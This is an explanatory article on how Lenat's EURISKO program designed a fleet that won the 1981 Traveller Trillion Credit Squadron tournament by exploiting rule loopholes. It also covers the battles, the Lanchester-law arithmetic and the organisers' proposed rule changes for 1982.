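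High Guard prices an asteroid hull by the cost of tunnelling it out. Boleyn, in *Planetoid Hulls*, gives that cost as 0.001 MCr per ton, against 0.1 for an ordinary hull before any adjustment for shape. The main ship's hull therefore cost about 11 MCr, where an ordinary one of the same size would have cost 1,110. However, the remaining rock takes up space. A player in *T5 armor layers and planetoid hulls*, another forum thread, puts the loss at 20% to 35% of the volume, with the higher figure for buffered hulls, so the main ship had about 7,200 usable tons out of 11,100. An ordinary hull with that much room would have cost about 720 MCr. For the same usable space, the asteroid hull therefore saved about 700 MCr, some of which went on engines big enough to push the extra rock.

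McKinney's text recommends such hulls for their relatively cheap, bulky protection, but they were more valuable in the tournament because they raised the limit on armour. An ordinary hull's armour factor could not exceed the tech level, which was 12 in 1981. According to a player in *Rock*, a thread about an asteroid ship, TCS clarified that a planetoid's free armour did not count towards the limit, so a buffered planetoid at tech level 15 could reach 21. The free armour is therefore 6, and the maximum at tech level 12 is 18, which is the main ship's figure.

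Armour in High Guard adds to the attacker's damage roll, and high totals cause no damage. One of the draft's readers worked out an example for Housman in which even a roll of 2, the best possible, does nothing to a ship with an armour factor of 20. The fleet's main ship had a factor of 18.

Another rule let a medium-sized ship carry as much armour as a giant one, because each point of armour takes the same share of a ship's tonnage whatever its size. *High Guard Armor Fix*, written by a player, calculates that fifteen points at tech level 15 take up 16% of both a 20-ton fighter and a million-ton dreadnought, and calls this a major flaw. On a real ship, plating of a given thickness takes a larger share of a small hull, because a small hull has more surface for its volume. The designers presumably wanted a simple formula, but it removed the main advantage a battleship should have had over a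 much smaller ship, so EURISKO could combine "more ships" with "more armour".

### Missiles that weighed nothing

Missiles in High Guard cost nothing, weighed nothing and never ran out. According to Housman, a triple turret weighed one ton, fired three missiles a turn and reloaded forever, and the rules mentioned magazines but never covered them. He called this easily the game's greatest problem and reported that some battles had lasted more than 400 turns without a result. In 400 turns, a single turret would have fired 1,200 missiles, which would weigh 60 metric tons at the 50 kilograms per missile given in a newer edition of Traveller.

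The rules describe battles in which missiles are a secondary threat. In McKinney's text, a battleship's many small batteries make it almost immune to missiles, and spinal guns decide the battle. The 1981 fleet used missiles as its main weapon. Its main ships had about 2,200 missile batteries in total if V means 29, or about 4,000 if each ship had 54. The whole fleet had only seven spinal guns, on the Cisors and Quellers.

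The sample ship in *What is a Safari Ship?* shows how little space and money this took, though it is a tech level 13 design. Its 62 triple missile turrets take up 62 tons and cost 140 MCr, while its spinal meson gun takes up 1,000 tons and costs 800 MCr.

A small missile battery could do little to a heavily armoured ship, but most rivals had light armour. To achieve a breakthrough, the missiles only had to knock out the weapons in the enemy's line, not destroy the ships. In *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a player replying to collins355 describes the main ships as a force that scraped away the enemy's weapons while its armour protected its own.

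### Weapons carried as padding

Nearly every player who looks at the designs asks about the feeble lasers and energy guns, which the rules for weapon damage explain. Each weapon hit destroyed one battery if the ship had several of that kind, but only lowered the battery's strength by a step if it had just one. Hans Rancke-Madsen, a player in the exchange between Munn and colleagues, added that under the original TCS rules the owner of the damaged ship chose which weapon was hit, and concluded that the extra weapons served as armour. Lenat likewise wrote that the solitary laser was there only to absorb damage.

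On the main ship, the laser battery has strength 3 and the energy gun battery strength 4. Each weapon hit lowers a battery's strength by one, so the owner could assign the first three hits to the laser and the next four to the energy gun, leaving every missile battery still firing after seven hits. If the rules counted sandcasters as weapons for this purpose, the ship could absorb eleven hits this way. A ship armed only with missiles would have lost a battery to each hit, or seven of its 29 after seven hits. Across 75 ships, the lasers and energy guns could absorb 525 hits.

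On the sample ship, one turret each of lasers, energy guns and sandcasters costs only about 6 MCr in total. The main ship kept an energy gun despite the weapon's low Worth because even one small battery was useful as something to lose in combat.

The rule was probably meant for large weapons, which ought to wear down before they fail, but it worked badly for them. Housman complained that spinal mounts lost strength too quickly to justify their price. He also wrote that designers in general were buying single batteries "not to fight with" but for the step reduction, so this trick was already common by the end of 1981.

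Kenneth Hagler noticed in Munn and colleagues' discussion that the Bee's two missile launchers appear to share one turret but fire as separate batteries. He thought this was a very nice idea and wished he had thought of it himself. Housman's draft has a clause against splitting a turret between batteries.

### Just inside the line

The rules often sort ships and crews into bands, and a design just below a boundary gets the better treatment. The Cisor, at 19,980 tons, and the Queller, at 19,600, are both just under the 20,000 tons at which a ship becomes easier to hit. The Bee, at 99 tons, counts as a small craft, but would not at 100. The game's designers presumably expected ships to fall on either side of these boundaries for other reasons.

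In Lenat's favourite example, EURISKO exploited the rule for crew hits, which cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. A crew of 370 fell to 100, and one of 82 fell to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first crew hit left 100 aboard, still enough to run the ship.

- With 99 aboard, the first hit leaves 10, and the ship is 89 people short.
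- With 100 aboard, the first hit also leaves 10, because the result has to be smaller than the starting number.
- With 101 aboard, the first hit leaves 100, one more than the ship needs.

Two extra people therefore made the first crew hit harmless. A second hit would cut the crew from 100 to 10. The game's designers probably wanted a quick way to show losses without counting individuals, and did not expect anyone to choose a crew size to exploit the rounding.

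The listing does not show which ship used this trick. It gives the main ship a crew of 131, the Garter 170, the Queller 263, the Wasp 19 and the Bee 2. The Cisor's crew is listed as a question mark, but its code indicates a three-digit number, so it is the only listed design that could have had exactly 101. The main ship may have benefited from a looser version of the trick. Its entry also mentions 35 marines, and if the 131 includes them, the crew proper numbers 96. A first hit would then leave 100 people on a ship that needs 96. Lenat's example may instead come from the 1982 fleet, since he wrote the paper after both tournaments and does not date the example.

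### The lifeboat and the ship built to kill it

High Guard makes small, agile ships harder to hit, presumably to help small craft survive, and originally no roll hit automatically. Housman noted that some ships became statistically impossible to hit, and that a player had to point a spinal mount at a fighter to kill it. McKinney's text, by contrast, treats fighters and light boats as little more than a distraction in a major battle.

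The Wasp is either the lifeboat that EURISKO found by accident or a descendant of it. It could hold the battle line alone while damaged ships withdrew for repairs, a threat that mattered in the last round of the tournament. Lenat's account of this ship differs from the listing. He wrote that the fleet had one such ship, but the listing has seven. He described the original lifeboat as unarmoured, but the Wasp has an armour factor of 18, as high as the main ship's. He also called the ship purely defensive, but the Wasp carries a bay of missiles.

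The lifeboat probably needed its missiles, because without an offensive weapon it could not have prevented a breakthrough when alone in the line, however hard it was to hit. The listing is the better source for the fleet as it fought, since Lenat was describing the ship's purpose for readers interested in artificial intelligence and referred them to a separate publication for the complete designs. The extra Wasps also made sense, because one lucky shot could have ended the plan if there had been only one.

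The Wasp was both agile and heavily armoured because it had no jump drive or jump fuel. TCS allowed such ships as long as larger ships in the fleet could carry them.

The Queller, armed with a particle accelerator of strength Q, was meant to destroy lifeboats. Lenat described it as having no armour, but its armour factor in the listing is 11, which was low for this fleet. He also singled out its computer as the largest possible, but every class had the same model 6. The three Quellers cost as much as six main ships, and Lenat admitted he was a little disappointed that no opponent brought anything like a lifeboat for them to shoot at.

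The Quellers were useful partly because they helped the fleet meet the 10% refuelling rule. A hollowed asteroid cannot skim fuel, and only the Garters and Quellers have a suitable shape. Together they hold about 60,300 of the fleet's 562,600 tons of fuel, or 10.7%, including the external tanks. Without those tanks, their share is 13%. The Garters alone would have fallen short of 10% with or without the tanks. This supports a suggestion in collins355's thread that the Garter, an armed tanker with no obvious use in a one-day battle, was included to satisfy the refuelling rule.

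### Drop tanks and the spirit of the contest

The tournament required a squadron capable of jump-3, and jump fuel takes up a tenth of a ship's tonnage for each parsec. The fuel would have filled 3,330 tons inside the main ship, almost half of the usable space. EURISKO's fleet carried it in drop tanks. A set for one main ship held 5,550 tons and cost 5.56 MCr, a trivial sum. With the tanks attached, the ship could jump and had agility 1. After dropping them, it had agility 2 but no fuel for another jump. Storing the fuel outside also left far more room for armour and engines than a ship with the same fuel inside would have had.

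Players still argue about whether the fleet should have been allowed. In Pete's forum thread about the two tournaments, *Eurisko and TCS*, a player called jec10 argued that GDW should never have admitted it because of its "egregious drop tank abuse". He conceded that the fleet may have followed the letter of the rules, but thought it broke their principle, since ships that cannot leave after a battle do not realistically meet a jump requirement. Hagler had similarly argued in 1995 that an enemy could shoot off the tanks, withdraw, and wait 30 days for the whole fleet to run out of power.

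Carlobrand, another player in Pete's thread, answered by quoting the tournament's conditions. The squadron had to be capable of jump-3 and each ship had to be capable of 1-G acceleration, but nothing required the squadron to be able to leave again. In a longer war, he added, freighters could have brought full tanks to the outer part of the system. He also thought that, in a game with an infinite supply of missiles, organisers invite accusations of bias if they reject a design as unrealistic without announcing the requirement beforehand. Pete agreed that a fleet built to the written rules was fair, but he called the lifeboat "extremely gamey" and thought the referee should have disallowed it.

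In the thread *What is a Safari Ship?*, one player argued that the crew and bridge should have been sized for the ship with its tanks on, in which case 131 people might not have been enough. Another replied that the TCS pages on external tanks didn't require a bigger crew, and that the rules meant the hull alone. Neither could point to a definition that settled it. The thread also shows that large drop tanks were not new. By one player's estimate, GDW's own Gazelle-class escort had tanks worth about 67% of its hull tonnage, compared with 50% for the main ship.

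The defenders have the better case on the letter of the rules. TCS required power plant fuel to be in ordinary tanks but let jump fuel go elsewhere, and the main ship divides its fuel this way. The rules also allowed warships with no jump drive if a tender brought them, and those ships would be just as stranded if the tender left or was lost. But a tender would have cost far more. In McKinney's example, a 200,000-ton tender carries 100,000 tons of warships over four parsecs. At that rate, the 75 main ships would have needed eight or nine such tenders.

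The critics have a stronger case about the purpose of the jump rule. It makes sense only as a way to keep entrants from bringing fleets that could fight but not travel, and the drop tanks let this fleet enter battle with almost none of the extra load that travel required. But the tournament never tested travel. One player in *What is a Safari Ship?* suggested that it could have made each surviving fleet jump to the next battle under its own power. A fleet left without its tanks would then have forfeited the second round. GDW accepted the design in 1981, and Lenat did not expect a ban on drop tanks until the 1983 rules.

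## How did the fleet win the 1981 tournament?

Lenat's fleet won all six of its battles at San Mateo, but only the first opponent fought to the end. Twenty battleships could not sink 96 cheap armoured ships fast enough, so later opponents gave up early. The last one, who had a fleet much like Lenat's, conceded because the repair rules would have let Lenat restart the battle whenever he was losing.

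### Six rounds at Dunfey's Hotel

The tournament took place at Dunfey's Hotel, according to a note Lenat published in the newsletter of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's artificial intelligence group. In the note's abstract, quoted in the games forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*, Lenat says he had never played a miniatures battle game of this type. The thread also quotes a 2009 article by Malcolm Gladwell, in which Lenat described pairs of players sitting at tables in an enormous hall, with an audience that grew as players were eliminated.

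Lenat's 1983 paper gives the fullest account of the battles. The first opponent fought until he had no ships left. The second did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. The next three resigned during their first or second round of combat, and the finalist also conceded without firing. Johnson mentions only one opponent who never fired, while Lenat's paper describes two.

By this account, Lenat fought between 8 and 11 rounds of combat in the tournament, five of them in the first battle. Most of his battles took only a few minutes. Housman reports that another TCS game that year ran to 550 rounds with no result, and that some players got through only three rounds in five hours.

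Opponents could resign so early because they could predict the result. With more than 2,000 missile batteries firing, good and bad luck largely cancel out. A reader who commented on Housman's draft refers to "statistical combat resolution", which suggests that players calculated average results for large numbers of shots instead of rolling dice for each. A player facing Lenat could therefore estimate both sides' losses in advance, round by round, until one fleet was gone.

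Lenat told Gladwell that people laughed at his fleet at first, stopped laughing around the third round, and began complaining to the judges around the fourth. This roughly fits the paper, since spectators might have kept laughing after the second opponent did his calculations. The paper mentions the tournament directors' chagrin at the result but no complaints from players. In the same interview, Lenat recalled the ships as having "absolutely no defense", which is less reliable, since the published designs have heavy armour. He may have been thinking of the enemy's spinal guns, which could destroy one of his ships with a single shot despite its armour.

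Almost all of this comes from Lenat. Johnson's account draws on Lenat's paper and an interview with him, so its matching figures are not independent confirmation. Lenat's paper refers readers to a 1981 report by Wiseman in the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society* for details of the victory. Loren Wiseman edited the magazine, and the report is presumably the unsigned article with the fleet's designs that Designers & Dragons lists. Clark's description of the article confirms that Lenat won at Origins but doesn't suggest that it covers the tournament round by round. The magazine therefore supports the win and the fleet list, but Lenat is the only source for the resignations and the battle figures.

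### Losing three ships for each one sunk

The usual opponent had about 20 ships with low armour, each with one huge spinal gun and many secondary laser-type weapons. The secondary weapons were almost useless against ships with an armour factor of 18, so the opponent had to rely on its spinal guns. Even if every spinal shot had sunk a ship and the opponent had lost none of its own, 20 guns firing once a round would have needed five rounds to sink 96 ships.

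In the first exchange of fire, about 15 of the enemy's 20 guns each sank one of Lenat's ships, and his fleet sank about five battleships. The table shows Lenat's figures for the rest of the battle. For illustration, it also includes a projection, not made by Lenat, of what would have happened if each ship had kept sinking enemies at the same average rate as in the first exchange.

| After exchange | Enemy ships reported | EURISKO ships reported | EURISKO ships per enemy ship | Enemy ships at constant rates | EURISKO ships at constant rates |
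|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 96 | 4.8 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 | 5.4 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 | 6.4 | 11 | 70 |
| 3 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 7 | 62 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 | 46 | 4 | 56 |
| 5 | 0 | Not given | None left to count | 1 | 53 |
| 6 | | | | 0 | 53 |

In the first exchange, Lenat lost three ships for each one he sank, but he had started with almost five times as many as the enemy. He lost 16% of his fleet and the enemy lost 25%, so his advantage in numbers grew and the enemy had fewer guns for the next round. The ships he lost were also worth less in total. Fifteen of his main ships cost about 156,000 MCr after the discount for building in series, while five enemy battleships cost about 250,000 MCr, assuming the enemy had spent the whole budget on 20 equal ships.

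Pete attributed the win to Lanchester's square law, a formula for battles that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. The law applies when every ship can fire at any enemy ship and sinks enemies at a constant average rate until it sinks. TCS comes close to this because it has no map, so a player can aim at any ship in the opposing battle line.

Let *E* be the number of enemy ships and *L* the number of Lenat's. Each enemy ship sinks *a* of Lenat's ships per exchange, and each of Lenat's sinks *b* enemy ships. In a continuous battle, the two fleets shrink at these rates:

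d*L*/d*t* = −*aE*

d*E*/d*t* = −*bL*

Multiplying the first equation by *bL* and the second by *aE* gives the same right-hand side, −*abEL*. The quantities *bL*² and *aE*² therefore fall at the same speed, and the side that starts with the larger one still has ships when the other has none. A fleet's strength can thus be measured as the killing rate of each ship multiplied by the square of the number of ships.

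The first exchange gives *a* = 15/20 = 0.75 and *b* = 5/96, or about 0.052. The strengths are then:

- Enemy: 0.75 × 20² = 300
- EURISKO: 0.052 × 96² = about 480

At these rates, 76 of Lenat's ships would have been about an even match for the 20 battleships, and he had 96.

The margin was probably smaller than that, because not all 96 ships fought. Lenat says he did not need to bring his specialist ships into the front line in this kind of battle. If only the 75 main ships fought, each sank 5/75 of a battleship in the first exchange, and the fleet's strength was about 375. The fleet would still have won, but its 46 survivors would have been the 21 ships held in reserve and only 25 of the main ships.

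The square law alone doesn't give small ships an advantage. Suppose a designer replaces each battleship with five ships that each have a fifth of its firepower and a fifth of its ability to survive fire. Having five times as many ships multiplies the fleet's strength by 25, but the lower firepower and lower survivability each divide it by five, which cancels the gain exactly. Small ships are better only if they keep more than their share of the large ship's firepower and survivability, taken together.

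Lenat's fleet had enough ships to outweigh the greater strength of each opposing battleship. In the first exchange, a battleship sank 14.4 times as many ships as one of Lenat's did, but it needed to sink about 23 times as many (4.8²) to make up for being outnumbered 4.8 to 1. The rules help to explain this shortfall because they let smaller ships carry equally thick armour and limited each spinal gun to one target per round.

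Taken further, this reasoning would lead to hundreds of tiny ships, but the tournament didn't allow that. Lenat gives a limit of 100 ships, and the 1981 conditions quoted in Pete's thread also limited each squadron to 200 pilots. In his article, Gladwell describes Lenat sending a thousand defenceless ships into battle, which would have broken both limits.

The constant-rate projection uses only the losses in the first exchange, so the second exchange is a small test of it, and the projected losses match the reported ones. After that, the battle Lenat reported ends faster than projected. Between the second and fourth exchanges, his fleet lost 24 ships, compared with 13 in the projection, and the enemy lost 10, compared with 7.

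Lenat's losses in those two exchanges are too high for the enemy's spinal guns alone to have caused. The enemy had 11 ships at the start of the third exchange and no more than that at the start of the fourth, so it could fire at most 22 spinal shots. If it lost ships evenly, it fired about 17, and each surviving battleship would have had to sink 1.4 ships per exchange. Damage from earlier rounds might explain some of this, since weakened ships are easier to sink. Or Lenat may have given rough numbers, as he did with "about 15" and "about 5" for the first exchange. The figures are good enough to show why his fleet won, but not to measure how well its ships fought.

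### The final and the threat to start again

The finalist's ships also had heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. Lenat's advantage over battleships would have counted for much less against them, and he might have lost. He won by explaining to his opponent what he would do if he began to lose:

1. He would leave only his small, very agile ship in the battle line and move everything else to the reserve.
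2. The enemy would fire at the agile ship round after round and almost always miss.
3. The damaged ships would repair themselves in the reserve.
4. They would then return to the line, and the battle would in effect start again.

He could repeat this as often as he liked. If he was winning, he would let the battle continue. After a few calculations, the opponent surrendered.

The opponent could presumably have repaired his own ships during the same lull, but this wouldn't have helped him much, because only Lenat could decide which attempts counted. If Lenat had only a 30% chance of winning each time the battle restarted, his chance of winning at least once in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97%. This slightly overstates his chances, because it assumes that every attempt starts with the same two fleets. Repairs could restore damaged ships but not destroyed ones, so Lenat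 would have had to withdraw before losing too many. The plan suited a battle between two heavily armoured missile fleets, because small missiles mostly knock out weapons and destroy few ships.

The finalist could not counter this because he had brought neither an agile ship of his own nor anything that could hit Lenat's. With an agile ship, he could have made the same threat, and Lenat would have had to send in the ships he had built to destroy lifeboats. By Housman's account, only a spinal gun could destroy such a small craft, and the finalist had few large weapons. The twenty-battleship fleets did badly against Lenat's main ships but were probably better equipped to shoot at his lifeboat.

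Waiting for time to run out might not have saved the finalist either. Housman reports that in some games the organisers decided the winner by counting all remaining ships, and in others they counted only those that could still fight or had a jump drive. Lenat's paper does not record which method, if any, the organisers used at San Mateo.

Pete thought the referee should have banned the lifeboat tactic and made the two fleets fight, in which case Lenat might still have won, but there is no good way to tell. Lenat had spent about a fifth of his budget on ships outside his main class, enough to buy about 19 more ships of that class. An opponent who spent that money on armoured missile ships could have had a stronger battle line, although he too needed some ships that could refuel the fleet. The first five rounds are little help in judging this, because Lenat's fleet faced mostly battleships.

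Lenat says that the runner-up's fleet was similar to EURISKO's but less extreme, without naming the runner-up or explaining how he designed it. Carlobrand, the player in Pete's thread who defended the drop tanks, guessed that the runner-up also overwhelmed his opponents with missiles but carried his ships to battle in tenders. *Note to Self* argues that this fleet would have beaten all the conventional ones too. That is plausible, since the runner-up had got through five rounds of a tournament in which almost everyone else brought battleships. So at least one other entrant had found that armour and small weapons could beat big guns. In the final, the important difference was the lifeboat, which cost Lenat less than 1,000 MCr out of a budget of a million.

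### The other tournaments of 1981

The tournament at the Origins games convention in San Mateo was one of three national TCS competitions that year, according to *Note to Self*. The other two were at Gen Con games conventions. Martin Misciagna won at Gen Con East in Cherry Hill, New Jersey, and Mike Moline won at Gen Con XIV, near Kenosha, Wisconsin. There was no play-off between the three winners, so Lenat's claim in the SIGART abstract that EURISKO became "the ranking player in the United States" rests only on its win at Origins.

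*Note to Self* adds that Lenat would surely have won a play-off, because people regarded the other two winning fleets as conventional. But Housman remarked that "Rocks" won that year and wrote of "tournaments" in the plural, which would be odd if the winners at Cherry Hill and Kenosha had both brought conventional fleets.

Housman is the more reliable source because he ran TCS tournaments and wrote within months of the events, whereas the blog post appeared 44 years later and gives no source for this claim. The claim may come from the magazine's description of Lenat's fleet as the "most unique", which Clark reported to Munn and colleagues, but the other two fleets could also have been unusual. Both accounts could also be partly right, since a player can build a battleship with a spinal gun inside an asteroid. Housman might call that a rock, while someone looking at its weapons might call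 it conventional. Housman may also have been counting smaller tournaments.

Lenat's chances in a play-off are hard to judge without knowing the designs from Cherry Hill and Kenosha. He would have been a strong favourite against two fleets of battleships, but he might have needed his lifeboat again if he had faced armoured missile ships.

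## How did the organisers change the rules for 1982?

According to Lenat, who gives few details, the organisers banned repairs during battle, made large weapons much cheaper, and closed most of the loopholes in the rules that the 1981 fleet had relied on. GDW had also planned to raise the tech level from 12 to 13 in 1982, following a schedule printed in the TCS book.

The full 1982 rules are hard to find. petedavies, who had the 1981 fleet list, Lenat's paper and both rulebooks, could only guess that special tournament rules "probably" applied that year. The most detailed evidence is Doug Housman's draft of rule changes, which records what one organiser wanted and why.

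### The draft in Lenat's files

Housman wrote that 1981 was drawing to a close, so he probably finished the text around the end of that year. The copy at Stanford has a file date of 4 February 1982. The text contains fifteen numbered proposals and a set of tables for pricing damage.

He may be the engineer described in the Traveller RPG Wiki's *Doug Houseman*, who had a degree in naval architecture, served in the US Navy from 1975 to 1987 and tested games for GDW in his spare time. The only evidence for this is the similar name, which differs by one letter.

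Two readers, signing as BE and THS, added comments to the draft. Both had heard some of the proposals before, since they noted where the text differed from what they expected, and BE mentioned conversations with "DH". Neither BE nor THS matches the initials of anyone Lenat thanked in his 1983 paper, so the two remain unidentified.

Housman had tried all of his changes in consolation rounds, the games for players already out of the main competition, and reported an "excellent reception". He planned to keep using them there in 1982 and to add each one to the main competition once it became official. The draft therefore shows what he proposed, but the organisers may have adopted only part of it.

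### The main proposals

The table covers the proposals that would have affected the 1981 fleet most directly. A "natural" 2 or 12 is the total on two dice before any adjustments.

| Problem | Proposed rule | Tactic affected |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out | A triple turret holds 30 missiles, enough for ten turns, and each ton of magazine holds 30 more | Firing missiles for hundreds of turns |
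| Dice could not hit some ships or damage others | A natural 12 always hits a fighter, and a natural 2 for damage earns a second roll against armour six points weaker | Leaving a lifeboat alone in the line; relying on very thick armour |
| Designers bought single batteries to absorb damage | One hit destroys a whole turret battery, except on ships under 500 tons | Carrying lasers and energy guns as padding |
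| Repairs were complicated and unrealistically fast | No repairs in tournament play | Repairing behind a lifeboat and restarting the battle |
| Fleets could leave their drop tanks behind with nothing to move them | Each fleet must bring tugs that can move all its tanks | Meeting the jump requirement at almost no cost |
| Games ended without a result | The fleet that loses the smaller percentage of its value wins | Stalling to avoid defeat |

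The ban on repairs is the simplest of these rule changes and the only one Lenat confirms. The others would have affected his fleet less than the table suggests, and several would have created new problems.

### Missiles and magazines

The rules deliberately simplified the game by making missiles free. According to a player's summary of the TCS book in *2009 PBEM Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament*, a thread about playing the game by email, the budget ignored ammunition, including missiles and reloads, and the cost of repairing battle damage. Housman objected to missiles being weightless, but not to their being free. He miscalculated the number of 50-kilogram missiles in a metric ton as 40 instead of 20.

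He aimed his limit at games like the one that ran for more than 400 turns, and it would probably have shortened them. It would hardly have affected Lenat's usual battles, because each turret held enough missiles for ten rounds and the longest of those battles lasted five. A designer who wanted twenty turns of fire needed one more ton per turret. The main ship had room for at most 111 turrets, so the extra magazines would have taken up no more than 1% of its hull.

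The proposal also meant more bookkeeping, because a player might have had to track the missiles left in each of the thousands of turrets on the 75 main ships. BE suggested assuming that every turret fires whenever its ship is in the battle line, and that destroying a turret also destroys its share of the missiles. The player would then only need to count the turns each ship had fired, but a ship would use up missiles even when it held its fire.

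Housman gave missile bays enough ammunition for thirty turns, three times as much as he gave turrets. The lifeboats in the 1981 fleet carried bays, so they could have kept firing long after the main ships ran out.

### Ships that nothing could hit

The proposal about lucky rolls needed rewriting almost at once. Housman had written that a natural 2 "always hits" on the damage table, but BE pointed out that it only gives the attacker another roll. Against an armour factor of 20, for example, the attacker would roll again as if the factor were 14. A second roll of 4 would damage a weapon, while a 9 would have no effect.

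The rule for a natural 12 had a different gap, because it covered only fighters. The Wasp, EURISKO's lifeboat, was 1,000 tons, ten times the size limit for small craft, but the published fleet list calls it a fighter, so a referee could have ruled either way. Under BE's version the classification didn't matter, because any natural 12 earned a second roll with 6 added, whatever the target.

Suppose a weapon needs 14 to hit, which two dice cannot reach. Under BE's version, the player must first roll a 12 (a 1 in 36 chance) and then at least 8 (15 in 36), so about 1.2% of shots hit, or one in 86.

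- Twenty such weapons would score one hit about every four rounds.
- The 1981 fleet's missile batteries, of which there were at least 2,000 or so, would score about 25 hits per round, before any defensive fire or armour.

If every shot has a small chance of success, the player who fires the most shots benefits most. The change would therefore have made the lifeboat vulnerable mainly to fleets like Lenat's.

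### Batteries and big guns

The proposal on batteries would have made the padding on EURISKO's main ship less effective but not useless. The ship's one laser battery and one energy gun battery could together absorb seven hits under the old rule, but would have absorbed only two under the new one, still at very little cost. A designer could have restored some of the padding by fitting several one-turret batteries instead of one strong battery.

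The exception for ships under 500 tons would have added another size boundary to the rules. The 1981 fleet had ships of 99 and 19,980 tons, each just below a boundary, so a designer who searched the rules as EURISKO did would probably have tried building ships of 499 tons.

Housman also wanted spinal mounts to survive longer. He proposed that one weapon hit in twenty should damage the spinal mount: the eleventh, the thirty-first, the fifty-first and so on. THS had expected dice to decide which hits counted, and warned that a fixed sequence could cause disputes when players worked out combat statistically, presumably because average results for a large volley don't put the hits in any order. If each ship kept its own count, players would also have known to withdraw a ship after ten weapon hits, because the next one would damage its spinal mount.

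Under another proposal, a target would lose some armour each time a "major weapon" rolled a natural 2 for damage. BE asked whether missile bays counted as major weapons. THS remembered a different rule, under which a ship lost one point of armour for every two critical hits its armour had stopped. People who had discussed the changes with the author therefore disagreed about what he had decided.

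### Deciding who had won

The rules also needed a way to end games that had no natural end. Housman proposed a limit of thirty minutes per turn, half for each player. That would have sped up games that got through only three rounds in five hours, but not a game of 550 rounds, which players must already have been resolving very quickly. BE recalled discussing a limit of thirty turns and asked whether it would apply as well. Even with both limits, a game could still take fifteen hours, so a tournament might have needed a limit on the whole game.

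The draft includes a method of scoring damage in unfinished games. The player adds the original value of every ship destroyed or abandoned to the cost of damage to the surviving ships, then divides the total by the money spent on the fleet. Each lost turret counts as 3 MCr, each lost bay as 50 MCr and each lost crew member as 1 MCr. The fleet with the lowest percentage wins.

This method would have suited the 1981 fleet, because in Lenat's typical battle he would have been ahead whenever time ran out. He had lost the smaller share of his budget after the first exchange. After the second, he had lost about 27% and his opponent about 45%, counting only ships sunk.

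The draft would also have made EURISKO's crew trick more valuable. Under the proposed tables, the first crew hit would have cost 89 MCr on a ship with 99 people aboard, but only 1 MCr on a ship with 101. The draft does not change the rule for crew hits.

The scoring method's definition of a wreck was seriously flawed. Housman counted a ship as a total loss if it had no jump drive, life support, power plant or fuel. He presumably had damaged ships in mind, but the definition, taken literally, would have counted every warship that relied on a tender for its jumps as lost before anyone fired. It would also have counted the seven Wasps as lost, although they cost too little to affect Lenat's score much.

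### Tugs for the drop tanks

Housman wanted fleets to bring tugs that could move all their empty drop tanks at an acceleration of at least 1 G, but he did not propose banning the tanks. The critics' main complaint about the 1981 fleet was that its ships could not leave after a battle. Tugs would have met this complaint, because they could keep the tanks out of danger and bring them back. Housman's example was a 500-ton tug with 6-G engines, which could pull 2,500 tons of tanks at 1 G.

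The 1981 fleet had about 509,600 tons of drop tanks. By this formula, it would have needed about 204 tugs of 500 tons, more than twice the number of ships Lenat could enter. But larger tugs could have done the job, and the fleet already had four Garters, 12,000-ton tankers with 6-G engines. Each could have pulled 60,000 tons, so together they could have moved almost half the tanks. Five more Garters, at about the price of seven of the 75 main ships, could have moved the rest. The rule would have made drop tanks more expensive, but a fleet could still have relied on them.

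THS thought the tugs should have to meet the tournament's minimum acceleration, which might be higher than 1 G. According to BE, Housman had said that ships with drop tanks would satisfy the jump requirement if they could make the full jump while dropping the tanks and jump at least one parsec while keeping them. The main ship could jump three parsecs with its tanks attached, so it would have passed.

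Housman also wanted a clearer rule against using robots to get round the limit on pilots. According to the forum summary in *2009 PBEM Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament*, a ship under 500 tons needed one pilot, one between 500 and 20,000 tons needed two, and a larger one needed three. With 200 pilots, a player could have at most 100 ships of the middle size, which is probably where Lenat's maximum of 100 came from. His 96 ships needed 189 pilots.

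### Attacks behind the line

The largest proposal, from Housman, would have changed combat by allowing "strafing" runs, in which ships at least two points more agile than the enemy fleet could fly past its line and attack the reserve. Lenat's threat in the final had relied on his damaged ships being safe in reserve. His fleet counted as having an agility of 0, so any ship with an agility of 2 or more could have strafed it, and a lifeboat would have done little to protect the damaged ships.

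The proposal added a lot of complexity. BE drew a diagram with seven positions for each side, and a table showing which ships could fire at which. He also found a new loophole just by reading the text. A strafing ship could place itself between two enemy ships in the reserve, and only those two could then fire at it. An attacker could therefore put a huge warship between two small fighters and face no other fire. BE suggested dropping that part of the rule, since the ability to fire at all the enemy's ships was perhaps enough of an advantage.

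### What the organisers adopted

Lenat says the organisers changed the rules to eliminate the "design singularities" that EURISKO had found. Of the changes listed in the draft, he gives only the ban on repairs as a specific example, and he says it made the unhittable ship almost useless. A lifeboat could still have delayed the end of a losing battle, and it is unclear how the organisers scored unfinished games in 1982.

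The organisers probably did more than ban repairs. Lenat writes that the new rules nullified most of the fleet's unusual features and made many of EURISKO's best designs "illegal or useless". A ban on repairs makes a lifeboat useless but not illegal, and it has little effect on the 75 main ships, which won most of their battles without any repairs. Some of Housman's other proposals, such as the rules on tugs and on dividing turrets between batteries, might explain the other effects Lenat describes, but no source confirms that the organisers adopted them.

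Large weapons became much cheaper, according to Lenat. Housman had also complained about their price, but he proposed making them last longer, and the draft has no price cut. The new tech level may explain the lower prices, if spinal mounts and power are as much cheaper at level 13 as a player in *Trillion Credit Squadron, the 1981 tournament!* reported. In that case, the organisers could have made large weapons cheaper without rewriting any rule. Lenat attributes the lower prices to "rules changes", which could mean either a rewritten rule or the new tech level. The rise in tech level was not a response to EURISKO, since *Note to Self* also reports that the level went up by one each year.

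Hollowed asteroids may have remained legal. Housman thought their advantage was still growing, but none of his fifteen proposals limits them directly. A higher tech level would have helped them slightly by raising the armour limit by one point. Under the formula that gave the 1981 ships an armour factor of 18, a buffered planetoid at level 13 could have reached 19. One player in the 1981 tournament thread wrote that the 1982 rules did not outlaw large groups of these ships, but he gave no source.

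The organisers probably still allowed drop tanks in 1982, since Lenat expected their removal only in the following year's rules. Tom R, a member of a Traveller mailing list, found a ban on them in a later collection of corrections to the TCS book, but not in his copy of the book. The correction he quotes is undated. A player in *What is a Safari Ship?* attributes the ban to EURISKO's fleet, which fits either year.

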